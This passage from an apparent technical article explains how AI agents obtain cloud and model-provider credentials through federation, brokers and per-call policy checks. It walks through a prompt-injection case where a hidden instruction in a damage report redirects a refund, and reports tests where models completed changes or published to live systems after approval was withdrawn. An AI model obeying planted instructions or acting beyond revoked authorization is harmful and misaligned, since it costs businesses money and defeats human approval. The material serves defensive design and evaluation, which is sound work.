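| Oracle workload identity | Oracle's managed cluster | Conditions in the access policy | A token for the pod's workload |
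| Oracle instance principal | Certificates on the machine | Nowhere, because the rule names machines | Access as the machine |

Google's exchange can take two calls. The documentation for OKD, a free distribution of Kubernetes, describes a setup in which the pod first exchanges its token at Google's token service, then uses the result to act as a Google service account. Several workloads can use the same account, so an administrator has to check both who may act as it and what it may do. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* describes a simpler route for Google's managed clusters, in which access policies can grant permissions directly to Kubernetes workloads.

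Federation does not guarantee that each pod has its own identity, as Oracle's two mechanisms show. OpenAI accepts tokens from Oracle instance principals, so a pod on an Oracle machine can call OpenAI's models without a stored key. But the token identifies the machine, not the pod. If two pods can both reach the machine's identity, a rule that accepts one also accepts the other, which recreates the shared node role the operator was trying to eliminate. Oracle's workload identity avoids this because its policies can require a particular cluster, namespace and service account.

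### Two lifetimes

The pod's token and the credential exchanged for it expire separately. A Kubernetes pod token lasts an hour unless the pod's configuration sets a different lifetime, which must be at least ten minutes. In the providers' examples, the lifetime is ten minutes in Mistral's *Workload identity federation*, an hour in OpenAI's example, and 24 hours in AWS's Pod Identity and OKD's Google example.

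On AWS, a program that uses IAM roles for service accounts can request a credential that lasts anywhere from 15 minutes to the role's maximum, which an administrator can set as high as 12 hours. The default is one hour. The 15-minute credential in the earlier calculations is therefore the shortest the shop can get this way. A program that uses Pod Identity can't choose the credential's lifetime. AWS's *AssumeRoleForPodIdentity* shows a request that contains only the pod's token and a reply that includes the expiry time. Google's access tokens last an hour by default. On any cloud, a program should read the expiry time from the reply instead of assuming one.

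The pod token is a bearer token, so anyone who steals it can exchange it for a credential. AWS doesn't tie the credential's lifetime to the time left on the token. A thief who presents a token in its last five minutes can still receive a credential that lasts an hour, or longer if the role allows it. A short credential lifetime therefore does little good if a copied pod token works for a day.

Pod Identity's token lasts 24 hours, but a copied token is useless on its own because AWS also requires whoever exchanges it to have an AWS permission to do so. The agent on the node has that permission, so an intruder who has also taken the node's credentials may be able to make the exchange.

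### SPIFFE, for workloads that no cloud vouches for

A self-managed cluster can act as an issuer without a cloud provider. Anthropic's *Use WIF with Kubernetes* explains that its API server signs pod tokens in the same way. Programs that run outside Kubernetes are harder to handle because no cluster can issue them a token. For example, the shop might have an old warehouse server that checks returned goods and needs to write to the refund queue.

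SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for identifying such workloads. Each workload gets an address-like name, such as `spiffe://shop.example/warehouse/returns`, and a short-lived signed document that proves the name is its own. SPIRE, the software usually used to implement SPIFFE, has a central server and an agent on each machine. An administrator records which processes are entitled to which name. When a process requests its document, the agent identifies the process and gives it the matching one, so the process never needs a password to obtain its first identity.

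The document can be a certificate or a JWT. For a JWT, the shop also has to publish SPIRE's public keys where the token service can fetch them. Anthropic then treats the token like any other, with the SPIFFE name as its subject. Anthropic's instructions cover virtual machines and physical servers as well as pods. OpenAI requires an issuer and an issue time, which the SPIFFE standard makes optional, and its SPIFFE route doesn't accept certificates.

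Deochake and colleagues considered SPIFFE but chose ordinary cluster tokens, because the large clouds accept those directly and they require no extra agents. That is sensible for a company whose workloads all run on Kubernetes. However, they describe only SPIFFE's certificates. Its JWT form removes much of the difference between SPIFFE and cluster tokens on the cloud's side. The company would still have to run SPIRE, whose signing key would become one of its most valuable secrets. An attacker with that key could produce a valid token for any workload, much as the intruder at Hugging Face did with a copied signing key.

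### The credential for a hosted model

The agent pods also need a credential for any outside company that hosts their model, and until recently this was nearly always a fixed API key. Anthropic made federation generally available for the Claude API on June 17, 2026, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026).

Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* defines three things that an administrator sets up. A *service account* is an identity inside the customer's Anthropic organization, with no password or email address. It is separate from the Kubernetes service account. A *federation issuer* records the cluster's issuer name and the source of its public keys. A *federation rule* connects the two by specifying the conditions a token must meet, the service account it maps to, and the scope and lifetime of the resulting credential.

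For the shop's agent pods, the rule would require the subject `system:serviceaccount:shop:agent` and an audience reserved for Anthropic. The program names the rule in its request, and Anthropic never searches for another that fits. This makes mistakes easier to trace, but each rule has to be safe by itself, because a strict rule gives no protection if a looser one leads to the same service account.

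Anthropic returns the same error message whichever check a token fails, so that an attacker can't work out the rule by trial and error. The administrator can find the actual reason in the authentication history.

The default scope gives a token the same access as an ordinary workspace API key, including files and managed agents. The agent pods should have the narrower `workspace:inference` scope, which the reference lists for programs that only call models. The reference says that per-resource and read-only scopes aren't available, although Anthropic's announcement promises "fine-grained scopes".

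The rule can set a lifetime from 60 seconds to 24 hours. The default is one hour, though the guided setup fills in ten minutes. The time left on the pod's token also limits the result:

Claude token lifetime = the smaller of the rule's lifetime and 2 × the time left on the pod's token

The Claude token always lasts at least 60 seconds. If the rule allows an hour and the pod's token has ten minutes left, the Claude token lasts 20 minutes. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, its access tokens last an hour at most and never outlive the token exchanged for them, so the same pod would get a token that lasts ten minutes.

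Anthropic also makes identity tokens single-use by default if they carry a unique identifier. A thief can't exchange a copy of a token that the pod has already exchanged, but can exchange one that the pod hasn't used yet. The single-use check can cause an outage if the pod needs a new Claude token before Kubernetes has replaced the pod token. With the ten-minute Claude token from the guided setup and a one-hour pod token, Anthropic's library tries to renew after eight minutes, two minutes before expiry. It reads the file again, but Kubernetes probably hasn't replaced the pod token yet, so Anthropic rejects the second exchange as a replay. A ten-minute pod token and a one-hour rule lifetime avoid this, because the first Claude token then lasts about 20 minutes, and the file holds a new pod token by then. An administrator can turn the check off, but only for the whole issuer, and Anthropic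 describes that as a last resort.

OpenAI's version has the same parts under different names. Its equivalent of Anthropic's rule is a "mapping", and OpenAI issues a token only if exactly one active mapping matches the request. The mapping can also narrow the token's permissions. If its permissions field is blank, the token gets all the access of its service account.

Mistral has a better way of recording the subject than having the administrator type it in. The administrator generates a random audience, gets the cluster to sign a token with that audience for the workload, and pastes the token into Mistral, which verifies it and reads the subject from it. This rules out a misspelled or overly broad subject and prevents someone from registering a workload they don't control. At runtime, however, Mistral's example uses the audience `api-gateway`. The shop might well use the same name for its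 own gateway, and tokens meant for that gateway would then pass Mistral's audience check.

OpenRouter gives customers access to many other companies' models, and its *Workload identity federation* describes a similar exchange for those on Business and Enterprise plans. For models that run inside a cloud, the cloud's own federation can handle the exchange. CrewAI, which runs agents for its customers, uses Google's federation to reach models on Vertex AI. It stores no Google key, but it does hold the key that signs its identity tokens.

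A company can therefore use federation with several of the main model providers, provided it removes the old API key, which can silently take precedence over the federated credential.

### A deployment across more than 100 clusters

Most of the evidence so far is documentation, which shows how federation is meant to work. Deochake and colleagues describe an installation at SentinelOne, a security company with more than 100 Kubernetes clusters and hundreds of thousands of cloud resources on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. The company had thousands of static credentials.

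The framework uses pod tokens that last an hour, with a fixed audience and exact subjects in the trust rules. It lets a pod on Google's Kubernetes service obtain an AWS role and a workload on AWS act as a Google service account. The paper reports an average credential lifetime of under 60 minutes. Setting up access between clouds took minutes instead of days, and checking access for audits took an estimated 80% less effort.

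These are the designers' own figures, and they don't explain how they arrived at the 80%. They also didn't compare thefts or intrusions before and after. The study is good evidence that a large company can run federation across three clouds and that it saves work, but much weaker evidence of how many attacks federation prevents.

The paper's formula treats the risk from static keys as proportional to the number of keys, their lifetime and the damage each can do. For federation, the formula uses the number of exchanges instead of the number of keys. The paper concludes that federation reduces the risk by several orders of magnitude, mainly because lifetimes drop from years to minutes.

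That conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. A program that always needs access uses 2,160 one-hour credentials in 90 days, which together last as long as a single 90-day key. The shorter lifetime therefore cancels out, and only the narrower permissions reduce the total. The formula leaves out the real benefit of expiry, which is to limit how long a stolen credential works.

A company manages a few issuers instead of thousands of keys, and the paper also claims that this makes administration almost constant. But somebody still has to write a trust rule for each workload that needs its own access, and one careless wildcard can undo the separation between workloads. For a sense of scale, OpenAI allows 50 issuers with 50 mappings each.

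### A genuine token for an unwanted action

The audience claim solves one form of the confused deputy problem, in which somebody takes a token meant for one service and presents it to another. Deochake and colleagues say that it directly solves the problem, but it has no effect on an agent that follows a stranger's instructions, because then the right workload sends the right token to the right service.

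The undeserved refund from the earlier example would therefore pass every check in the exchange if the broker requested the credential without a policy decision. All 400 sessions share the `broker` subject, and the token has no claim for the session, customer or order, so even a perfect trust rule can establish only that the request came from the broker.

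## Requiring a policy decision before a credential is issued

Even a good policy protects the shop only if nobody can get a tool role without a policy decision. If the refund role's trust rule also accepts the agent pods' own tokens, as the loose wildcard rule did, the pods can bypass the policy.

Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* describes a similar mistake at real companies. Researchers found in 2023 that some companies had let GitHub's automation service obtain AWS roles without checking the token's subject, so any GitHub user could write an automated job that took over such a role.

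### Two ways to make the broker unavoidable

The simpler remedy is to let only the broker assume tool roles. In the shop, each tool role needs the exact trust rule shown earlier, with the broker's service account as its only subject. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) adds a second barrier for agents that manage cloud infrastructure. An organization-wide AWS rule denies high-risk changes to every caller except the broker and the sessions it opens, so a careless trust rule elsewhere doesn't let an agent make those changes.

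The other remedy turns the broker into a token issuer. After an allow decision, it signs a one-minute assertion that names the decision, the tool and the agent:

```json
{
  "iss": "broker.shop.example",
  "sub": "allow:refund-queue:refund-agent",
  "aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367260
}
```

The refund role's trust policy accepts only this issuer, subject and audience. The cluster is not a listed issuer, so AWS rejects any pod token used to request the role, whatever the pod's service account.

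The subject contains three facts because AWS can't test arbitrary claims. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, lists the five claims that a trust policy could traditionally test: audience, original audience, subject, authentication method and email. AWS's *How do I resolve OIDC IdP federation errors in IAM?* warns that a rule with an unsupported condition produces an error. Session tags, which are labels on a cloud session, let a policy test some additional facts. A code sample, *Snippet demonstrating how to setup AWS Federation for an OIDC provider*, puts tags in the token and tests them in the trust policy. The shop could put the decision's identifier in a tag.

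The two remedies differ most when an attacker takes over the broker. If the tool roles trust the broker's identity, the attacker can assume all three roles for any call. The broker in He and Yu's design first checks a certificate that a separate service has signed for the proposed change, but AWS doesn't check that certificate, so the attacker can skip this check. Their security proof assumes that the broker is not compromised.

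An attacker who compromises the broker gains more if the broker signs assertions with a key in its own memory, because a copied key still works after the attacker has left. A signing service that never releases the key prevents copying, but an attacker in the broker can still use the service to sign assertions. It's safer for the policy decision point to sign, because the broker then can't create an assertion for a call that the policy has denied.

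| What the tool role trusts | What an intruder in the broker gains | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|
| The broker's identity | Every tool role, for any call | Removing the intruder, then waiting for copied tokens and credentials to expire |
| Assertions signed with a key in the broker | Every tool role, for any call, from any machine | The same steps, plus replacing the signing key |
| Assertions signed by the decision point | Credentials for calls that the policy has allowed | Removing the intruder, then waiting for copied assertions and credentials to expire |

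The shop should probably start with the broker's identity, because that adds no signing key to protect. Signed assertions become worthwhile once the decision point runs separately and can sign them. With either remedy, an intruder who controls the decision point can get any call allowed.

An assertion is also a bearer token, so the broker should exchange it without passing it to the agent. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), the broker ties each token to one workload, which makes a stolen copy useless elsewhere. An ordinary AWS trust rule doesn't add that protection. For tools outside AWS, the broker may not need its own signing key, since AWS can sign a token that identifies an AWS principal to an outside service.

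### What goes into a decision

The policy decision has to be made where there is enough information to judge the call and enough control to stop it. Surapani and colleagues compare six possible places, from a guard beside the model to the service that holds the data. A check close to the model has more information about the task, but code can bypass it. A check at the data service is hard to bypass, but often the only information available there is which credential the caller used. The broker combines both advantages because it controls the credential and receives a decision based on the task.

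For each proposed call, the decision point works through these checks:

1. **Agent and user.** Trusted code verifies the workload's token, as described earlier, and uses the session record to find the kind of agent and the customer.
2. **Task.** The ticket system supplies the ticket and its type, such as a damage claim.
3. **Tool.** The policy lists the tools that this kind of agent may use for this task. A ticket reader has no refund tool.
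4. **Arguments.** Each value must have the right type and be within its limits, and sensitive values must come from an approved source.
5. **Resource.** Trusted code finds the actual object behind a name. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) gives the example of a request to read `config.txt` that would really open `.env`, a file that often contains secrets.
6. **Earlier calls.** Two harmless calls can do damage together, such as reading a private file and then sending an email.
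7. **Result.** The decision point allows the call, denies it or refers it to a person.

The decision point denies a request by default when no rule matches, when a check fails, or when it can't get a fact it needs. The broker that He and Yu describe likewise refuses a change if it can't check whether the approval has been revoked.

The model supplies the tool name and the arguments, which the decision point treats as a request. Everything else has to come from trusted code:

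| Input | Trusted source | What could happen if the model supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and user | The verified token and the session record | An order analyst could claim to be a refund agent |
| Task | The ticket system | A planted instruction could turn a delivery question into a damage claim |
| Order details | The order table | The model could repeat a false price from an email |
| Origin of a value | A log of tool outputs | The model could attribute a stranger's account number to the payment record |
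| Earlier calls | The decision point's log | The model could leave out a refund it had already sent |
| Human approval | The approval system | A document could claim that a supervisor had agreed |

A small internal service can look up the order details for the decision point, which then still needs no cloud credential of its own.

Surapani and colleagues warn that a policy depends on facts that are hard to capture, such as the purpose of a call. If trusted software can't supply the purpose, the policy either refuses too many calls or relies on the model it is supposed to control. Microsoft similarly advises against treating a prompt as an authorization boundary. It also wants each downstream service to recheck roles and permissions on every call, because an agent's coordinating software may have made a mistake.

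### A refund rule and a planted instruction

A rule for the shop's refund tool could look like this, in an invented notation:

```text
tool send_refund
  agent      is a refund agent
  task       is an open return or damage claim
  order      belongs to the customer on the ticket
  recipient  comes from the order's payment record
  amount     is no more than the customer paid, less earlier refunds
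  history    includes reading this order in this session
  refer      if the amount is over $100
  allow      one call, starting within 30 seconds
otherwise deny
```

Now suppose a customer's $45 kettle arrives cracked. She mistakes a fake website for the courier's, downloads a damage report from it and attaches the report to her ticket. The report contains a hidden instruction to send the refund to a new account ending in 4471. The refund agent follows the instruction and proposes a $45 refund to that account.

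Most of the checks pass. The session belongs to a refund agent, the ticket is an open damage claim, the order is the customer's, and the amount is what she paid. But the account number appears only in the attachment, which the policy treats as untrusted, and the payment record contains a different account. The decision point denies the call, so the broker never contacts the token service and AWS creates no credential.

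The rule would deny the same call if the model had copied the wrong number by mistake, so it doesn't need to recognize the hidden text as an attack. The decision point can return the reason for the denial to the agent, which can then propose a refund to the account in the payment record. A customer who wants the money in a new account has to change accounts through a process that verifies her identity.

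As with the order number earlier, having ordinary code fill in the recipient is safer still. Checking where a value came from is useful for arguments that code can't supply, such as the recipient of a new bank transfer a user has requested.

### AgentCap's test results

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes and tests a system with rules of this kind. Its sample rule for sending money allows one call within 30 seconds and protects the recipient. The policy engine issues a signed permission, and a separate gateway checks it before the tool runs. This permission is AgentCap's own token, not a cloud credential, but a broker could require such a token before requesting a credential.

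AgentCap labels the fields in each tool's output as trusted or untrusted. A call fails if a protected argument is supported only by untrusted fields. The policy can also require that an earlier step has happened in the same session, and it can prevent a session from holding two dangerous permissions together. The model declares its own purpose for each call, which only stops the agent from using a permission listed for one purpose while declaring another and doesn't prove that the declared purpose is true.

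The researchers used two collections of tasks in which attackers plant instructions. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked versions, covering banking, travel, Slack and office work. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases. The researchers ran each collection with and without AgentCap, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and measured how often the attacker's action succeeded and how often the agent finished the user's original task:

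| Test and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Task completion under attack without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

AgentCap also lowered the completion rate for tasks without attacks by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Its rules sometimes blocked a legitimate call because an earlier step was missing or no trusted field supported an argument. Progent, a competing system, did worse on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, completing 59.64% of attacked tasks. The same model generated Progent's policies at runtime, and these often did not cover legitimate arguments.

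The attacks that still worked with GPT-4o show where the rules were incomplete. Some only changed the agent's written answer, which a tool check can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect or planted a value in a field that nobody had labeled as untrusted.

Each result comes from a single run, so small differences between the figures may be due to chance. The researchers wrote the policies from the benchmarks' own task descriptions, although they finished them before testing and included no rules for particular attacks. A company can't list its users' future requests as completely as those descriptions list the tasks. The benchmark attacks also weren't designed to find gaps in AgentCap's policies, whereas a determined attacker's would be. The zeros are encouraging, but they don't establish that real attacks would fail.

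AgentCap itself adds very little delay. Issuing a permission takes a median of 0.067 milliseconds and checking it takes 0.080. These figures leave out the cloud exchange, which takes far longer.

AgentCap's trust score needs care in a shared fleet. Each agent's score starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its current value after each denial or suspicious result. After three such events in a row, the score is 0.274 and AgentCap blocks the agent. This contains an agent that keeps testing the rules, but a stranger could plant three forbidden requests to stop legitimate work. If all 40 refund agents shared a score, one ticket containing such requests could block them all.

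### Tying an approval to one call

An allow decision has to apply only to the call that the decision point examined. Otherwise, an attacker could get approval for a $45 refund and then change the amount or the recipient. The usual method is a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes:

approval fingerprint = hash(session, tool, arguments, order number, order version)

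The broker computes the fingerprint again just before it requests a credential. If the two fingerprints differ, it refuses. The software must put the arguments in a standard form before hashing them, because an extra space or a different field order would also change the fingerprint. He and Yu's system sorts the fields and removes optional spaces.

The hash only detects changes, and anyone can compute one, so the decision point has to sign the approval or keep it where the agent can't write. The broker in *Names Are Not Objects* stores approvals outside the agent's sandbox and ties each one to the agent's session environment, the tool, the arguments and the actual object. Each approval expires after ten minutes and can be used only once. If someone replaces the approved file before the approval is used, the approval no longer matches.

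*SUDP* (2026) has the user sign the exact operation. A separate component checks the signature and uses the secret on the user's behalf, so the agent can neither forge the approval nor see the secret.

Two copies of a request may arrive at the same moment, so recording that a call has finished is not enough to enforce single use. Before requesting a credential, He and Yu's broker inserts the approval's identifier into a database table that rejects duplicates, so only one copy can succeed. In *Agenra* (2026), a failed tool call also uses up its approval. This is inconvenient but sensible for payments, because a tool can report a failure after the money has been sent. He and Yu allow a retry only if the broker can prove that the first attempt changed nothing.

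*Agenra* requires a call that needs approval to match an unused approval and also pass the ordinary policy check, so a reviewer's consent to one email can't override a limit on the number of emails.

Agent products already in use have failed to limit their actions to what was approved. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for three agent products, all with published fixes. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen had hidden. In the other five, something changed after the approval; for example, someone could rewrite an approved script before it ran. These advisories are examples of how approvals fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because 13 of the 17 concern one product, OpenClaw.

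### When the facts change before the call runs

Suppose a supervisor approves a $150 refund at 10:00 and withdraws the approval at 10:02, after the warehouse reports that the returned box was empty. The agent sends its request at 10:03 with the same arguments, so the hash still matches. The system can detect the withdrawal only by checking the approval again.

Just before a change, He and Yu's broker compares the facts behind the approval with the current state of the cloud. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) includes a similar check, in which the broker confirms that a machine no longer receives traffic before an agent shuts it down. However, a strict comparison can reject requests unnecessarily. In He and Yu's simulation, refusing a request after any change led the broker to reject 4.2% of requests, even though some of the simulated changes were as minor as a new description.

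Most of the added delay comes from requests to the cloud. On AWS, He and Yu's broker adds a median of 136.9 milliseconds to a firewall change that would otherwise take 85 milliseconds. Checking the current state accounts for 85.3 milliseconds of the added delay and obtaining the credential for 46.7. The paper gives 105.2 milliseconds for the credential in one place, but only 46.7 fits the total. Skipping the state check reduces the added delay to 51.6 milliseconds, which may be reasonable for reading a photo but not for sending money.

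The broker also rejected every request in nine kinds of simulated attack and failure, with 1,000 cases of each. The designers chose the cases to match their own checks, so the test mainly shows that the software did what they intended.

Conditions can still change in the fraction of a second between the last check and the action. Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization*, in which the service that makes a change also checks its authorization, as part of the same indivisible operation. The service makes the change only if an approval for that exact change is still in force and the facts the approval depended on are still true.

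A single approval must meet all the conditions. Suppose a supervisor approves a refund when the order record is at version 7, and another refund then moves the record to version 8. A second supervisor approves a refund at version 8 but later withdraws that approval. A program that checks the conditions separately could let the refund through because the first approval is still live and the second matches the current version, even though no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, rejects this combination.

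If one service manages approvals and another makes the change, they can't easily check everything in one operation. Instead, the approval service issues a *reservation*, a single-use permission for one exact change that expires quickly. The other service uses up the reservation in the same operation as the change. A reservation can remain valid after someone withdraws the original approval, so the change can still go through until the reservation expires.

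In the shop, after the executor writes to the refund queue, another program reads the queue and sends the money. That program should check the approval and use it up, because it is the shop's last chance to stop the payment. If only the executor checks, withdrawing the approval while the message is waiting has no effect. The 30-second limit in the sample rule covers the write to the queue, so the payment approval has to last at least as long as a message normally waits there.

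### How models responded to a withdrawn approval

Santos-Grueiro tested whether models could follow such changes without enforcement. Five models worked on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an update to a record. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, the experimenter withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. The counts below are tasks that the agents completed without authorization:

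| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Fable are lower because its provider refused some requests. A notice helped every model, but the status tool helped much less, mainly because most models rarely used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Qwen never did. Some of the failures without a signal were unavoidable because the agent could not discover the change.

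With the check built into the service, no unauthorized change went through, but this was guaranteed because the service and the grader applied the same rule. More usefully, the service refused none of the legitimate changes in the undisturbed runs. In 42 cases per model, the agent had an authorized way to continue after a refusal. Qwen found it in 9 of those cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 30.

In a separate test, coding agents (GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet) had to publish a bug fix but lost permission to publish to the live system partway through each run. When the service checked only that the code repository was in the expected state, the agents published to the live system in all 12 runs. When it also checked the permission, they published to the live system in none of the 12 matching runs and to an approved test system in 11 of them.

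Ordinary measures of task completion can miss this kind of failure. On three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, an existing benchmark, four of the models changed a customer's account after the experimenter had withdrawn permission. The official scorer gave them full marks because it checked only the final database.

CommitGate's complete process with a reservation takes a median of 47 to 57 milliseconds. Its selection logic adds an average of less than one millisecond compared with a simpler program that performs the same checks. A bigger problem arises when many agents try to change the same record. When 16 workers held approvals for the same version, the first change moved the record to a new version and the service refused the other 15. An agent whose request is refused has to read the record again and get a new approval.

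### Harm through a permitted tool

These checks cannot establish that a permitted refund is deserved. A customer who lies about a cracked kettle passes every line of the sample rule if she has a real order and uses her own bank account. He and Yu likewise claim only that their broker enforces an approval, not that the approved change is a good idea.

Argument checks still remove many of the worst outcomes. They can limit the amount, fix the recipient and confine a query to one customer's orders. They work poorly on free text. An email tool can confirm that the recipient is the customer on the ticket, but the message might contain another customer's address. Surapani and colleagues point out that such a call has valid arguments but violates the purpose of the task. Preventing the session from reading the other customer's record is more reliable.

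AgentCap can also stop a session from having both access to sensitive data and a way to send messages outside the company. That restriction doesn't suit the shop's refund agents, which have to read an order and reply to the customer. The shop could split the work between two sessions, but any text passed between them would need its own checks.

A human reviewer can catch problems that a rule misses. For example, a reviewer might notice that the photo shows a toaster and not a kettle. To do this, the reviewer needs to see more than a yes-or-no question. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the operation, its destination, the arguments, the kinds of data involved and the documents that influenced the request. The reviewer should also be able to edit the arguments or approve a narrower request.

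The shop can't send every call to a person for review. If the policy referred one in 20 of the refund agents' 240 calls a minute, a single reviewer would have five seconds for each, and would probably start approving them without reading. The $100 threshold keeps the number of referrals down, but an attacker who learns of it can avoid review by asking for $99.

Thirty claims of $99 would each pass the rule but together cost the shop $2,970. The decision point can keep a daily total for each customer and for the whole shop, and refer further refunds to a person once either total is too high. This requires a record shared across sessions, because a stranger can spread the claims over many tickets.

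Limits on accumulated use are harder to set for information than for money. An order analyst may need to read several orders to answer one question, and a count of those reads doesn't show whether the last one was necessary. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of security mechanisms against seven requirements and found limits on accumulated use the weakest area, with no family rated above "partial". The ratings are the judgment of two of the paper's authors and cover only the work they reviewed, but they show a real gap in per-call authorization. An agent can stay within its permissions on every call and still collect far more data than its task requires.

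## Limiting the credential and keeping it away from the model

A tool role grants more access than a single allow decision, because the role covers every call the tool could make. The shop's attachment role, for example, can read all customers' files. If the broker assumed that role with its full permissions to fetch the photo of one cracked kettle, the credential would also give access to the files on every other ticket. The broker therefore has to narrow the credential to match the decision, then deliver it somewhere the model can't read it.

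### What a restricted session may do

When a program assumes a role on AWS, it receives credentials for a temporary session. The broker can include a *session policy* in its request, which is an extra policy that applies only to that session. AWS lets a session policy remove permissions from the role but never add any. A company can also set organizational limits, which cap what anyone in its AWS accounts may do. Roughly:

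effective permissions = (role's policy ∩ session policy ∩ organizational limits) − explicit denials

The symbol ∩ denotes the actions that every policy allows. An explicit denial is a policy statement that forbids an action even if another policy allows it. The formula omits the broker's own permissions because a caller temporarily gives them up in exchange for the role's, according to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*.

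A session policy doesn't limit access that a resource's own policy grants directly to the individual session. Storage buckets, queues and a few other resources have such policies. If a bucket's policy names the session, AWS adds the grant after creating the session. If the bucket's policy grants access to the role instead, the session policy still limits that grant. AWS confirms that leaving an action out of the session policy has no effect on a grant to the individual session, so removing that grant requires an explicit denial.

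This is easy to get wrong because a session's full name includes a label that the caller chooses. If a bucket's policy grants access to the attachment role's session `reader`, every session of that role that the broker labels `reader` gets that access, regardless of its ticket. The shop should grant access to roles instead of sessions, or have each session policy explicitly deny everything outside its own ticket.

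### One ticket's attachments

Suppose the cracked kettle is ticket 5123, and the shop keeps its files under `tickets/5123/` in a bucket named `shop-attachments`. The attachment role can read everything under `tickets/`. For this call, the broker adds the following session policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-attachments/tickets/5123/*"
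  }]
}
```

The bucket's own policy denies access to files that a virus scanner has moved into a `quarantine` folder. If the organizational limits allow all the actions below, the results are:

| Request | Role's policy | Session policy | Bucket's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read `tickets/5123/photo.jpg` | Allows | Allows | No denial | Allowed |
| Read `tickets/5124/photo.jpg` | Allows | Doesn't allow | No denial | Refused |
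| Delete `tickets/5123/photo.jpg` | Doesn't allow | Doesn't allow | No denial | Refused |
| Read `tickets/5123/quarantine/report.pdf` | Allows | Allows | Denies | Refused |

The slash after the ticket number matters as much as the colon did in the trust rules, because without it `tickets/5123*` would also match ticket 51230. An example in Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview* allows access to objects whose names start with `customer-a`, which would include those of a customer named `customer-ab`.

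The broker should take the ticket number from the session record, not from the model's arguments, and check that it contains only digits. If an attacker could replace the number with an asterisk, the policy would cover every ticket.

Listing files needs a separate permission because it is an action on the bucket, not on an object. Google Cloud warns that a condition on object names therefore allows reading but blocks listing, unless the condition also checks the prefix in the list request. The attachment reader doesn't need permission to list files if the ticket system supplies their exact names.

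The main weakness of a session policy is that the caller decides whether to send one. An intruder who controls the broker can leave it out and receive everything the role allows, so the role itself still has to be narrow. Session policies also can't exceed 2,048 characters in total, according to AWS's *AssumeRole*, and AWS separately limits the compressed size of the policies and session tags together. A policy that lists hundreds of files would be too long, but one that names a single prefix fits easily.

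Pod Identity also supports session policies, but an administrator attaches the policy to the association, so every call from those pods gets the same limits. According to AWS, a change can take up to ten seconds to reach the pods, which receive credentials with the old permissions until then. To limit each call separately, the shop's broker has to assume the tool role itself and send the policy with that request.

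### Which clouds can narrow a credential

| Cloud | Mechanism | Services | How narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Session policy | Services that use AWS access policies | Whatever actions, resources and conditions the service supports |
| Google Cloud | Credential Access Boundary | Cloud Storage only | Objects whose names start with a prefix |
| Azure | User delegation shared access signature | Blob and Data Lake Storage, with others in preview | One stored object |

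On Google Cloud, the broker exchanges an ordinary access token for one with a *Credential Access Boundary*, a list of up to ten rules that limit what the new token can do. Google Cloud's *Create a downscoped short-lived credential* recommends that the broker obtain cryptographic material for a set period, such as an hour, and create the narrowed tokens itself, which avoids a request to Google for each one. But whoever holds that material can presumably write a broader boundary, so both the material and the original token have to stay in the broker.

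Azure's equivalent is a *shared access signature* (SAS), a signed set of parameters that a program adds to a storage address. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* describes the kind that uses a cloud identity instead of the storage account's fixed key. This kind of SAS permits only the actions that it lists and the identity is also allowed to perform. The broker first requests a signing key, which can last up to seven days and sign any number of SAS tokens. An intruder who copies that key can grant themselves everything the identity allows, so the shop should request a key that expires much sooner.

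A SAS can also limit which IP addresses may use it, though Microsoft warns that requests then fail if the client is in the same Azure region as the storage. Microsoft has announced a preview that extends these signatures to tables, file shares and queues, down to a single table entry or queue message.

Where a cloud can't narrow the credential, the best substitute is a separate identity for each tool. For services other than storage, Google Cloud likewise recommends creating several service accounts, each with a different set of roles. If the shop ran on Google Cloud, its order tool and refund tool would each need their own account. This doesn't separate customers, though, and creating an identity for every customer quickly becomes impractical. An AWS account, for example, has a quota of 5,000 roles.

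The executor then has to keep each customer's orders separate. It can build each order query itself, using the customer number from the session record, so that the model can't retrieve anyone else's orders. Even on AWS, the executor has to enforce some limits itself, because a session policy can restrict a credential to sending messages to the refund queue but can't check whether a message contains $45 or $4,500.

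### Choosing a lifetime

A credential should last as long as the slowest legitimate call, with some margin for retries, unless the provider's minimum is longer:

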